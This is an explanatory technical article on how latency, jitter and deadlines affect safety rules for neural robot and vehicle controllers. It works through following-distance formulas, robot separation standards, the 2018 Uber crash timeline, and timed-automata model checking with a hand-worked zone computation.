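# Deadlines, latency and timing semantics in safety constraints for learned controllers

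## What does it mean to put a time limit on a controller?

A controller is the part of a machine that reads the sensors and sends commands to the motors. Cruise controls and autopilots are controllers, and every robot arm has one. Safety rules for such machines often include a time limit. For example, a robot must stop within a set number of milliseconds, or a car must always be able to brake before it reaches the one ahead. Such a rule is a time-bounded obligation, meaning that something must happen within a stated span of time or stay true throughout it.

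Computer scientists call a system "real-time" when meeting its time limits is part of working correctly. Erickson and Anderson write in *Soft Real-Time Scheduling* that all such systems must produce results that are both correct and on time. Speed alone doesn't determine whether a controller meets its limit, since a slow controller can meet a generous limit in every cycle and a fast one may occasionally miss a strict limit.

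Any proof that a controller meets a time-bounded obligation needs a timing model, which is a set of assumptions about when the controller observes, computes and acts. These assumptions were seldom exactly true even for simple controllers. Cervin, Henriksson and colleagues wrote in *How Does Control Timing Affect Performance?* (2003) that control theory normally assumes evenly spaced measurements and a negligible or constant delay, and that real computers rarely deliver these. Neural networks have considerably widened the gap between assumed and actual timing.

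### One cycle on a time line

Suppose a controller sends fifty commands per second. At time zero it reads the sensors. It computes for 5 milliseconds (ms) and sends a command to the motors, which apply it unchanged until the next one arrives. At 20 ms the controller reads the sensors again, and at 25 ms it sends the second command.

The control step, Δt, is the time between two successive commands, here 20 ms. Engineers also call it the period, and its inverse is the control frequency, here 50 hertz (Hz). The inference time, δ, is the time from taking an observation to having the action ready, here 5 ms. "Latency" is a looser term for any delay between an input and the output that depends on it. The inference delay, d, is δ divided by Δt and rounded down, which gives the inference time in whole control steps. Here d is zero because the computation takes less than one control step. Sample-and-hold,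 called zero-order hold in the control literature, means applying each command unchanged until the next one arrives.

In practice, timing varies from one cycle to the next, and this variation is called jitter. If the second computation takes 9 ms instead of 5, the second command leaves at 29 ms, 24 ms after the first, and the third follows only 16 ms later. Cervin (2003), in *Using Jitterbug to Derive Control Loop Timing Requirements*, measures jitter as the largest latency minus the smallest, separately for the delay in reading the sensors, which other programs on the same processor can increase, and for the delay between that reading and the command.

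Longer sampling periods and longer latencies both worsen control, and a designer can partly make up for an increase in one by reducing the other. In Cervin's example, a servo motor controller that sampled every 25 ms with no latency scored the same on a standard measure of control quality as one that sampled every 10 ms with a latency of 10 ms.

Safety also depends on the decision gap and the reaction time. The decision gap, T, is the longest time that may pass between two decisions of the controller. The small controller makes a new decision in every cycle, so its decision gap is 20 ms. Reaction time runs from an event in the world to the first action that takes account of it, and it depends on when in the cycle the event happens. If the event happens just before the controller reads its sensors, the response comes 5 ms later. If it happens just after, it has to wait almost 20 ms for the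 next reading, so the response takes nearly 25 ms. In general, the reaction time lies between δ and δ + T. *FASTER* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses reaction time for neural robot policies and shows that every value in this range is equally likely if latency is constant and events happen at random moments.

### A robot arm and 300 milliseconds

The running example from here on is a robot arm controlled by a neural policy. People sometimes reach into the arm's workspace, and whenever someone does, the arm must come to a complete stop within 300 ms. This number is illustrative and doesn't come from a standard.

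Rules of this kind exist in practice. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory cell in which a neural network estimates how much of two regions around the workstation an obstacle fills. The robot stops completely if the obstacle fills more than 0.1% of the inner region. It slows to 70% of its normal speed if the obstacle fills more than 0.1% of the outer region alone, which reaches 0.3 to 0.6 metres beyond the table. The monitor's developers call it a research prototype and do not claim it is a certified safety system.

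In the illustrative rule the clock starts when the person crosses the boundary and stops when the arm is at rest. Suppose that the policy needs 100 ms per computation and takes a new observation every 300 ms, and that the arm carries out actions from the previous plan in the meantime. Next to the small controller, its timing looks like this (all the numbers are invented):

| Quantity | Small controller | Neural policy |
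|---|---|---|
| Control step Δt | 20 ms | 20 ms |
| Inference time δ | 5 ms | 100 ms |
| Inference delay d | 0 steps | 5 steps |
| Decision gap T | 20 ms | 300 ms |
| Reaction time | 5 to 25 ms | 100 to 400 ms |

The policy takes more than 300 ms to react to a third of all entries, although its average reaction time of 250 ms looks acceptable. In those cases the rule is broken even if the arm can stop instantly. The control step is the same in both columns. An arm that receives fifty commands per second may still be following a plan made several hundred milliseconds earlier.

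Computation is only part of the delay between the camera's view and the robot's motion. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Real-Time VLAs*, measured the other parts as well on a real robot. The camera's time stamp lagged the actual image by 17.7 ms, and the image took another 32.8 ms to reach the computer. The model ran for 61.6 ms on average, with a spread of about 6 ms, and the motors needed 15.3 ms to turn a command into motion. The total is about 127 ms, slightly less than half of it from the model, and network transfer and queues would add more. Wu and colleagues then cut the model's time to 22 ms, but this leaves the other 66 ms unchanged. When comparing published latencies, it therefore matters when the timing starts. Lu and colleagues, for instance, start timing when the robot transmits the observation, so their figure excludes the camera's own delay.

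### Why neural policies are slower and less regular

A classical control law is a short formula written by an engineer, such as "push back in proportion to the error". It takes the same few arithmetic operations in every cycle and can run extremely fast. Franka Robotics' *Troubleshooting* guide describes a 1,000 Hz loop for the company's research arm, in which the network round trip and the computation together must take less than 1 ms.

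A learned controller, or policy, is a function whose parameters come from training, either on recorded demonstrations or by trial and error. In current robotics it is often a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The most obvious reason its timing differs is its size. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) cites a model with 3 billion parameters, meant for control steps of 20 ms, that spends 46 ms processing its input before it begins generating an action. A model with 7 billion parameters, already optimised for speed, needed 321 ms on a data-centre processor, which is more than the 300 ms rule allows in total. Newer work is faster, but even the 22 ms of Wu and colleagues is longer than a 20 ms control step.

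Timing also depends on the hardware. Large neural networks run on accelerators, mostly graphics processors, which may also serve other programs or be reached over a communication network. Two decades ago, Cervin and colleagues listed reasons why timing varies on ordinary processors: tasks interrupt and block one another, run times depend on the data and the state of memory caches, and messages arrive after varying delays. They also pointed out that off-the-shelf components are designed for good average performance and not for the worst case, which a safety rule has to cover.

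Many policies make up for slow computation by outputting several future actions per call, known as an action chunk. The robot executes part of each chunk before switching to the next. This keeps commands coming at a steady rate but lengthens the decision gap.

Some controllers deliberately vary the amount of computation. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to decide, at each decision point in games such as Pac-Man, how long a planning program should search for a better move. The search lasts from one to four frames of the game, or about 110 to 440 ms on the processor they used, and a quick reflex policy supplies the moves in between. Their method beat every fixed search time they tried. A bound on the inference time, however, has to cover the longest search the network may choose.

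### Three assumptions about time

Timing models differ in detail, but most of them lean on one or more of three assumptions.

Instant reaction means that the controller's action follows its observation with no delay. Standard reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, assumes this, because the world stands still until the agent has decided. Many robot simulators work the same way; *Reflex* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks pause the simulated world while the policy computes. In *VLALagBench*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) let the world keep moving during the computation, and a latency of 100 ms cut the success rate on one task with a slowly moving target from 71.5% to 40.5%. On another task, the rate fell less, from 86.5% to 74.0%, so the effect of latency depends on how much precision or continuous motion a task requires.

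A known, constant delay is fairly easy to handle mathematically. The designer adds the action still under way to the description of the current situation, and the usual theory applies again. Muppidi and colleagues explain why this becomes awkward when the delay varies between decisions.

Fixed frequency means that commands arrive at equal intervals. In *vla.cpp* (2026), a robot arm with a nominal rate of 20 actions per second carried out between 17.7 and 5.0, depending on which software backend ran the policy, because it waited for each new chunk. Checking that a controller is stable at the slowest and fastest rates does not guarantee that it is stable when the rate varies. *Robust Control Design for LTI Systems with Sampling-Time Jitter* (Schwarzmann and Lunze, 2026) describes a control loop that is stable if every interval is 15% too long, and also if every interval is 15% too short, but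 diverges when long and short intervals alternate. This can happen because each interval multiplies the state of the system by a matrix, and a product of two different matrices can make the state grow even though either matrix, applied repeatedly on its own, would shrink it.

Known action duration means that each command acts for exactly the time the model assigns it, usually one control step. *From Tabletop to Walking Bot* (2026) reports that on a walking robot with an arm, new one-second plans replaced the old ones before the motion could settle, which made the movements jerky and imprecise. Commands can also last too long. According to Wen and colleagues, a robot that waits for its policy between chunks commonly holds its position and its last gripper command. The final command of each chunk therefore lasts longer by the full inference time.

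A controller can satisfy one of these assumptions and violate another. For example, the neural policy in the table above always sends a command every 20 ms, but its reaction is far from instant.

### Late actions, wrong actions and two kinds of deadline

A late action would have been correct if it had come sooner, whereas a wrong action would have been a mistake at any moment. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), a test of programs that watch household robots for danger, includes a case in which a robot with a watering can was about to spill water on a radio. The monitor recognised the hazard and issued a halt command at 2.33 seconds, before the impact at 2.60 seconds. Delays in the rest of the system added 1.56 seconds, so the robot did not stop until 3.89 seconds. A shorter delay between the command and the stop might have saved the radio, as might an earlier warning, but more training in hazard recognition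 would not have. A test that only compares a policy's outputs with the correct answers would count this halt command as a success.

The consequences of missing a deadline depend on whether it is hard or soft. Erickson and Anderson define a hard real-time system as one that is incorrect if any computation misses its deadline. Their example is the program that moves an aircraft's rudder. A soft real-time system can miss some deadlines and still be correct. A video decoder running at 50 frames per second has 20 ms for each frame, and if it takes longer, the picture skips but nobody is hurt. To guarantee hard deadlines, the designer has to make very pessimistic assumptions and usually has to buy more computing power than the system normally needs.

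Real machines mix the two. The research arm with the 1,000 Hz loop expects a command every millisecond, and any cycle in which the command is late is a deadline miss. According to Facebook Research's *Troubleshooting* page for the same make of arm, the robot stops for safety after 20 misses in a row, so a single miss is tolerable.

The 300 ms rule is a hard deadline because one late stop can injure someone, so average response times are of little use for it. In *Tripwire* (2026), a model watches camera pictures and halts a robot's policy when, for instance, a person gets in the way. One check takes 240 ms on average, which was fast enough for the disturbances in those experiments. But the system checks only about four pictures per second, so a person who appears just after one picture is not detected until the next, and the halt may come nearly half a second after the person enters. Some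 checks take longer than average, and the arm still needs time to brake. A guarantee for the rule needs an upper bound on each of these delays, including the network's worst-case execution time, which is the longest its computation can take on the given hardware.

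## Where do the time limits in safety rules come from?

Engineers usually derive a deadline from a distance, such as the gap to the car ahead. They subtract the machine's braking distance and divide the rest by its speed, which gives the longest reaction time the controller can safely have. If the reaction time is already known, the same calculation in reverse gives the distance the machine has to keep.

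### Following another car

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, worked this out for cars. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, begins with the ordinary duty not to hit the car in front. In the worst case they consider, the front car is travelling at speed u and suddenly brakes with deceleration B. The rear car, travelling at speed v, takes ρ seconds to respond, and during that time it may even speed up with acceleration a. It then brakes with a deceleration of at least b until it stops. The smallest safe gap between the two cars is

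D = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

or zero if the result is negative.

- vρ is the distance the rear car covers at its original speed before it responds.
- ½aρ² is the extra distance it covers if it accelerates during that time.
- (v + aρ)²/(2b) is its braking distance from the higher speed it has then reached.
- u²/(2B) is the front car's own braking distance, which gives the rear car more room.

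Comparing where the two cars stop is enough. The rear car brakes more gently than the front car, so after their speeds match, the front car is slower and the gap keeps shrinking. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped.

A car that hasn't yet noticed the braking ahead may well be speeding up, so the acceleration term is less pessimistic than it may look. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, points out that no real controller could follow a rule that left out the response time.

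As an invented example, suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s².

| Response time ρ | Distance covered before braking | Rear car's braking distance | Front car's braking distance | Minimum gap D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 4.0 m | 52.0 m | 25.0 m | 31.1 m |
| 0.5 s | 10.3 m | 55.1 m | 25.0 m | 40.4 m |
| 1.0 s | 21.0 m | 60.5 m | 25.0 m | 56.5 m |

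Increasing the response time from 0.2 seconds to 1 second adds 25.4 m to the required gap, although the car covers only 16 m in the extra 0.8 seconds at its original speed. The other 9.4 m are needed because the car may accelerate before it brakes, and mostly because a faster car needs more distance to stop. Each extra 100 ms adds a little over 3 m. Solving the formula for response time gives a deadline for a given gap. A car that keeps a gap of 40 m has 0.49 seconds to begin braking, and one that keeps 30 m has 0.17 seconds.

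The value of ρ has to cover the longest reaction time. A car with the timing of the neural policy in the running example can take up to 400 ms to react, so it would need a gap of 37.2 m. In the formula, the brakes work at full strength as soon as ρ ends, so ρ also has to include the time they take to build up force.

The rule also covers what the car must do when the gap becomes too small. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define a "proper response" in which the car may do anything for ρ seconds except accelerate faster than a, and must then brake with at least b until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stopped car must not start while the gap is unsafe. Their proof is by induction over time. The car starts at a safe distance. Whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the definition of D rules out a collision during the proper response, which ends with the car either at a safe distance again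 or at rest. The same argument then applies to the next episode. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) applies formal verification to the distance rules.

This proof suits learned controllers because it does not depend on how the car chooses its actions. A neural network can choose any action as long as the car respects the acceleration limit and begins to brake in time. But the proof no longer applies if the car takes longer than ρ to react even once, or if the front car brakes harder than B.

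The rear car can't know how hard the car ahead can brake. The most cautious choice is an infinite B, which treats the car ahead as if it were standing still. In the example, this would increase the gap for a half-second response time from 40.4 m to 65.4 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that an infinite B would prevent normal traffic, and that regulators should choose reasonable values for all four parameters, including ρ. A deadline derived from the formula therefore depends partly on physics and partly on an agreement about what drivers may expect of one another.

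### Numbers in a vehicle regulation

UN Regulation 157, on cars that keep their lane automatically, sets a minimum gap to the vehicle ahead. In the text that the legal database Lexploria reproduces, this gap is the car's speed multiplied by a prescribed time, which rises from 1.0 second at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h. The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations (2020) lists 57 parties to it.

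This is a time gap, not a reaction time. The two are equal only if both cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard and the rear car does not accelerate, in which case D reduces to vρ. With the accelerations in the table above, the 26.7 m that the regulation requires at 60 km/h would leave the rear car only 0.36 seconds to respond.

The rule for cars that cut in uses something closer to a reaction time. The automated car has to avoid the collision only if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. For situations without a specific rule, the standard is what a competent and careful human driver could achieve, which does not specify a time.

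According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), a broader set of rules for fully driverless cars will take effect in January 2027 and require manufacturers to test their systems rigorously, submit to safety audits and monitor the cars continuously.

### Keeping a robot away from people

A robot arm has less room than a car, and a person may walk straight toward it. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people, contains a formula for the distance at which the robot has to slow down or stop. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, set it out as

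Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Sp is the protective separation distance. Sh is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and stops. Sr is how far the robot moves while it reacts, and Ss is how far it moves while it brakes. C is how far a body part can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. Zd and Zr are allowances for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

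If the system does not measure the person's speed, the designer assumes a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, so each extra 100 ms of reaction time adds 16 cm to Sh. The robot also moves during that time. An arm moving toward the person at 1 m/s covers 10 cm, which brings the total extra separation to 26 cm. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) gives a higher walking speed of 2.0 m/s for people closer than half a metre, which raises the total to 30 cm.

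A rule like the 300 ms limit in the running example could come from this formula. Suppose the arm moves toward the person at 1 m/s and needs 200 ms to brake evenly to a stop. If it takes 100 ms to react, the person walks 48 cm before the arm stops, and the arm moves 10 cm before braking and another 10 cm while braking. The boundary then has to be 68 cm away, plus C and the two allowances. With the neural policy's longest reaction time of 400 ms, that 68 cm becomes 146 cm. If an engineer moved the boundary out that far, a 600 ms rule could replace the 300 ms one, and the policy could meet it. However, the larger zone would take up more floor space, and the arm would stop more often because people would cross the boundary more often.

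ISO (2025) has since moved most of the specification's requirements into the second edition of ISO 10218-2, its standard for industrial robot applications. Clause 5.14.5 covers speed and separation monitoring, and Annex L covers the separation distance. The annex is normative, so an application must follow it to conform to the standard. The standard applies only to industrial workplaces and excludes household products and service robots that the public can approach, so it does not cover a neural policy running on a robot in a home kitchen.

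The related standard ISO 13855 covers the placement of protective devices in general. According to Drives and Controls, its 2024 edition likewise multiplies an approach speed by a time and adds two more terms. DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's accident insurers, confirms that the walking speed of 1.6 m/s also applies to sensors that monitor a three-dimensional space.

Bricher and Müller measured how long a robot takes to slow to a safe speed when a neural network monitors the people near it. They timed the response from the flash of a lamp in the camera's view. In five minutes of testing, the longest latency was 305 ms for a network that estimates a person's pose and 812 ms for one that outlines each body part. A person walks about 49 cm and 130 cm in those times, respectively. Such a short test does not establish an upper bound, however, and Bricher and Müller note that safety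 standards call for worst-case execution times with margins for jitter and hardware faults.

With the 812 ms latency network, the robot still finished its task in 22.8 seconds on average, compared with 27.0 seconds with a conventional laser scanner. The network located people much more precisely than the two networks that treat the body as a whole, which reduces Zd. Although the experiment involved only one person and one task, it shows that a slower detector can need less distance overall if it is accurate enough.

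### How much time is left once an obstacle appears?

A designer can choose a following distance or a boundary in advance. When an obstacle suddenly appears, the distance is given and the controller has to work with the time that remains. Sharma, Qiu and Srivastava (2026), in *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears*, calculate this "reaction-time budget" for a car approaching a stationary obstacle. With L for the distance to the obstacle, v for the car's speed and b for its deceleration, the budget is

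L/v − v/(2b)

With an obstacle 40 m away, a speed of 20 m/s and a deceleration of 7 m/s², the controller has a budget of 0.57 seconds to start braking. At 25 m/s, the budget is −0.19 seconds, so even a controller that reacts instantly would hit the obstacle.

Sharma and colleagues ask whether a car could send its camera images to a remote computer and still brake in time. The inference time and the network round trip must together fit within the time budget. Otherwise, the brake command arrives too late to prevent the collision, even if the model recognised the obstacle correctly and the brakes respond at their normal speed. Late detection uses up the same budget, so recognising an obstacle half a second after it comes into view leaves half a second less for computation and transmission.

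One experiment compared onboard and remote object detection in a driving simulator with a car, a truck and a motorbike. A small onboard computer needed 95 ms per picture to run a medium-sized detection network. A powerful graphics processor, standing in for a remote data centre, needed 29 ms to run a larger and more accurate network, and the simulated connection added a median of 22 ms. The remote setup stopped the vehicles farther from the obstacle, mainly because the larger network detected it almost 20 m earlier. At 60 miles per hour, a vehicle takes about 0.75 seconds to travel 20 m, whereas the remote setup's 44 ms advantage in latency corresponds to only 1.2 m.

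The advantage of remote inference shrank when the connection was slow. With network delays of 55 to 65 ms, a fast truck using remote inference began to brake too late, and with even rarer and longer delays this also happened at 40 mph. Both setups had passed a pre-deployment check that the average response fit within the 100 ms between images. Passing this check is weak evidence of safety, because the time available to respond depends on the vehicle's speed, its brakes and the distance at which the obstacle comes into view.

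The comparison also leaves out delays that are the same for both setups, such as the camera's, but a safety check has to include them. At 60 mph, the 66 ms of delay that Wu and colleagues measured outside the model would add another 1.8 m of travel.

The system is also designed to delay braking until the network has detected the obstacle in several pictures, so that a single mistaken detection does not trigger an emergency stop. At ten pictures per second, each additional picture adds 100 ms to the delay.

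### One second of deliberate delay

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; the system classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
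| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distances with laser light, detects an unknown object; the system predicts that it will stay where it is |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification changes several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that it will travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | The system registers an unknown object partly in the car's path and plans to steer around it |
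| 1.2 | The system predicts a bicycle fully in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible, and "action suppression" begins |
| 0.2 | Action suppression ends; an alert sounds and the system plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The human operator takes the steering wheel |

The system lost most of the time before the suppression began. Whenever it changed its classification of the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was walking across the road. The design also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. As a result, the system took 4.4 seconds after first detecting her to recognise an emergency.

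Action suppression held back the system's braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. It applied whenever avoiding a collision would require a deceleration above 7 m/s², or one that built up faster than 5 m/s³. Uber told investigators it feared that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. The concern was legitimate, since hard braking can cause a collision from behind. But the pause relied on the operator, and the system did not alert her when it began. She had been looking down, where her phone was streaming a television show, until about a second before the impact.

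The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much the one-second delay raised the impact speed. When the suppression began, the car was about 22 m from the woman and travelling at 43 mph. Braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 mph, but braking equally hard one second later would have reduced it only to about 37 mph. The actual impact speed was 39 mph, because the system was designed not to brake hard if it could no longer avoid the collision.

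Like the pause, the limit on how quickly deceleration could increase built in a delay. At a maximum of 5 m/s³, deceleration takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², but only 1.2 seconds were left. Under that limit, even immediate braking would have slowed the car by only 8 or 9 mph.

The car's manufacturer, Volvo, later simulated its own emergency braking system, which was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo's system would have started to brake 1.4 seconds before the impact. In 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement, this slowed the car enough for her to get out of its way, and in the other three the impact speed was below 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates somewhat how well the Volvo system would have performed.

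A pause that guards against false alarms adds to the reaction time, just as slow computation does. At 20 m/s, the speed in the following-distance example and almost exactly the speed limit on the road where the crash happened, one more second of response time requires over 30 m of additional distance. After the crash, Uber changed the program to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even if this can only make the impact less severe.

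## How do timed automata state and check a deadline?

A limit such as 300 ms is only useful if an engineer can check that the arm meets it every time. Tests can't cover every moment of entry and every inference time. In model checking, the engineer describes the system as a mathematical model, and a program searches all of the model's possible behaviors. Alur and Dill (1994), in *A theory of timed automata*, developed what became the standard model for systems with time limits.

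### Clocks, guards, resets and invariants

A finite automaton is a diagram of circles and arrows. The circles, called locations, are modes of the system, such as "computing" or "braking". The arrows, called edges, are events that take the system from one mode to another. A timed automaton adds clocks, which start at zero and all advance at the same rate. Three kinds of label connect the clocks to the diagram:

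- A guard is a condition on an edge, such as y ≥ 80. The automaton can take the edge only while the condition holds.
- A reset sets a clock back to zero when the automaton takes an edge. From then on the clock shows the time since that event.
- An invariant is a condition on a location, such as y ≤ 100. The automaton may stay there only while the condition holds.

A guard permits a move but does not force it, so without invariants an automaton could stay in one location forever. Alur and Dill originally ruled this out by requiring a run to pass through certain locations infinitely often. Bengtsson and Yi explain in *Timed Automata* that several tools later adopted invariants because they are simpler.

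A state of the automaton consists of a location and a value for every clock. From any state, either time passes and all clocks increase by the same amount, or the automaton follows an edge instantaneously.

Larger models combine several automata that share events. Alur and Dill's example is a railway crossing with a train, a gate and a controller. The train sends a signal more than two minutes before it enters the crossing. Exactly one minute after the signal, the controller orders the gate to close. The gate closes within another minute, so the gate is always down when the train arrives. The rule "the gate is closed while the train is inside" contains no time limit, but the model violates it if the timing constraints are removed.

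### An observer for the 300 ms rule

Alur and Dill also require that the gate never stays closed for more than ten minutes. They express this with an additional small automaton that resets a clock when the gate goes down and checks it when the gate comes up. This automaton is an observer, meaning that it follows the system's events without influencing them.

The robot arm's rule needs an observer with one clock, x, and three locations:

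- In Idle, the observer waits. If a person enters while the arm is moving, it resets x and goes to Waiting.
- In Waiting, it returns to Idle when the arm comes to rest. If x exceeds 300 first, it can go to Error.
- Error has no way out.

The observer can ignore a second person who enters while it is in Waiting, because a stop early enough for the first person is also early enough for the second.

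Checking the deadline now means checking whether the arm and the observer together can ever reach Error. UPPAAL, a model checker that Uppsala University and Aalborg University first released in 1995, can check reachability properties like this one. If Error is unreachable, the arm meets the deadline in every run of the model. If it is reachable, the tool can show a run that leads there, so the engineer can see what went wrong. Bengtsson and Yi remark that UPPAAL's users seldom ask whether something will happen eventually, and that deadlines seem to matter more for timed systems.

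### Putting a neural policy into the model

A network with billions of parameters is too large to model as an automaton, so modelers usually replace it with a component that specifies only that the answer arrives at some time between a lower and an upper bound.

Suppose that the policy in the running example needs between 80 and 100 ms per computation and still takes an observation every 300 ms. As in the earlier distance calculation, the arm needs 200 ms to brake. A second clock, y, measures the time since the latest observation and, once braking begins, the time since the brake command. After a person has entered, the model looks like this:

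| Location | What happens there | Invariant | Edge to the next location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old plan | The arm follows a plan made before the person entered | y ≤ 300 | At y = 300 the policy takes an observation; reset y |
| Computing | The policy processes the first picture that shows the person | y ≤ 100 | At y ≥ 80 the arm receives the brake command; reset y |
| Braking | The arm slows down | y ≤ 200 | At y = 200 the arm is at rest |

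The model assumes that the policy recognises the person in the first picture and responds by braking. A proof about the model therefore covers only timing, and the policy's ability to recognise people needs separate evidence. The interval for inference time also ignores any link between that time and the scene. Even if long computations happened only in scenes without people, the model would still allow the longest one to coincide with a person's entry. The model also leaves out probabilities, so it can't show that a failure is rare.

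The upper bound has to cover the worst-case execution time. Designers can sometimes choose a network to fit a given bound. *End-to-End Low-Level Neural Control of an Industrial-Grade 6D Magnetic Levitation System* (2025) describes a neural controller that must finish each computation within 250 microseconds, because the machine runs 4,000 control cycles per second. This limit led to a network of four recurrent layers with 256 units each.

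When a policy's response time has no reliable bound, an engineer can put the bound on the component that carries out its commands. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a design in which this component begins a fallback manoeuvre when a command or the policy's time-limited authority expires, and a late answer can't restore that authority. A timed automaton can express this time limit with one clock and one invariant. The invariant limits how long the arm can run without a valid command, but it limits the age of the observation behind the command only if the expiry time counts from the observation.

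An engineer can keep some of the policy's decisions in the model by building a finite abstraction, which means dividing all possible situations into finitely many cells and working out which actions the network might choose in each. The model then treats all situations in a cell alike, so it may contain failures that the real policy never produces. The number of cells also grows quickly with the number of variables. Ten intervals for each of six joint angles make a million cells, and adding the six joint speeds makes a trillion. Dividing camera images directly in this way is infeasible.

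### Why infinitely many clock values can be checked

Clock values are real numbers, so even a model with three locations has infinitely many states. Alur and Dill showed that it is enough to distinguish finitely many groups of them, which they call regions. Guards compare clocks with fixed numbers, and a suitable unit of time turns these into whole numbers. Two states in the same location then allow the same sequences of later events if they agree on

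- the whole part of every clock, unless both values are above the largest number with which the model compares that clock,
- which clocks stand exactly at a whole number, and
- the order of the clocks' fractional parts.

The whole parts of the clock values determine which guards hold now, except those that depend on a clock being exactly at a whole number. The order of the fractional parts determines which clock reaches its next whole number first. For example, y reaches 1 before x both from x = 0.3 and y = 0.7 and from x = 0.5 and y = 0.6, though after different delays. Once a clock passes the largest number in the model, its exact value no longer affects any guard.

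Two clocks whose largest numbers are 2 and 1 have 28 regions: 6 points, 14 line segments and 8 open areas. In the robot arm's model with the 300 ms observer, all numbers are multiples of 20 ms. With 20 ms as the unit, both clocks have a largest number of 15, which gives 1,474 regions per location. If the shortest inference time were 81 ms instead of 80, the unit would have to be 1 ms and the count would rise to 542,404. Alur and Dill warn of this kind of growth when the delays in a system have no common divisor.

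### A zone computation by hand

Tools avoid most of this growth by working with zones. A zone is a set of clock values defined by limits on single clocks and on the differences between clocks, and one zone can cover thousands of regions. In Bengtsson and Yi's example of a light switch, the model has over 50 states when built from regions and 8 when built from zones.

The search needs three operations: letting time pass, intersecting the zone with a guard, and resetting a clock. In the robot arm's model, the search starts at the moment of entry, when x is 0 and y can be anything from 0 to 300.

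| Location | Operation | Resulting zone (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Old plan | Person enters | x = 0, 0 ≤ y ≤ 300 |
| Old plan | Let time pass while y ≤ 300 | x ≥ 0, y ≤ 300, 0 ≤ y − x ≤ 300 |
| Old plan | Guard y = 300 | 0 ≤ x ≤ 300, y = 300 |
| Computing | Reset y | 0 ≤ x ≤ 300, y = 0 |
| Computing | Let time pass while y ≤ 100 | 0 ≤ y ≤ 100, 0 ≤ x − y ≤ 300 |
| Computing | Guard y ≥ 80 | 80 ≤ y ≤ 100, 0 ≤ x − y ≤ 300 |
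| Braking | Reset y | 80 ≤ x ≤ 400, y = 0 |
| Braking | Let time pass while y ≤ 200 | 0 ≤ y ≤ 200, 80 ≤ x − y ≤ 400 |
| Braking | Guard y = 200 | 280 ≤ x ≤ 600, y = 200 |

The arm comes to rest between 280 and 600 ms after the person enters. The observer can reach Error because x can exceed 300 while the policy is still computing. With the larger safety zone and the 600 ms deadline considered earlier, no clock zone would contain a value of x above 600. The nine lines of the calculation cover every moment of entry and every inference time in the interval, so they prove that the arm would meet that deadline.

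The program needs the limits on differences between clocks. Both clocks advance at the same rate, so x − y stays constant while time passes. If the program stored only the ranges of x and y, the second-to-last line would become 0 ≤ y ≤ 200 and 80 ≤ x ≤ 600. The guard y = 200 would then allow stopping times as short as 80 ms, which are impossible because braking alone takes 200 ms.

### How a computer stores a zone

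Programs store zones as difference bound matrices. Each clock has a row and a column, and so does a reference clock that always reads 0. Each entry is an upper limit on the row's clock minus the column's clock. After the guard y ≥ 80, the zone in the Computing location has this matrix:

| | 0 | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | −80 | −80 |
| **x** | 400 | 0 | 300 |
| **y** | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The 300 means x − y ≤ 300, and the −80 in the last column means 0 − y ≤ −80, or y ≥ 80. The limit x ≤ 400 is not in the model. The program derives it from x − y ≤ 300 and y ≤ 100 by treating the clocks as points and the limits as distances between them, so that the tightest limit between two clocks is the length of the shortest path between them. In *Zone-based verification of timed automata*, Bouyer, Gastin and colleagues (2022) say a matrix is in normal form when every limit in it is as tight as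 possible.

The three operations take little computation when the matrix is in normal form. To let time pass, the program deletes the upper limits on individual clocks, here 400 and 100, and then applies the location's invariant as it would a guard. To reset a clock, it overwrites that clock's row and column with those of the reference clock. To add a guard, it tightens one entry and corrects the others, which takes a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of clocks.

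Contradictory limits form a cycle whose bounds add up to a negative number. For example, no state in this zone has x > 600, because the zone requires x ≤ 400 and −600 + 400 is negative.

### The search and its cost

UPPAAL's basic algorithm keeps one list of zones to explore and another of zones it has explored. It takes a zone from the first list and stops if the zone contains an error state. If an explored zone for the same location already covers this zone, the algorithm drops it. Otherwise, the algorithm adds the zone to the second list and its successors to the first.

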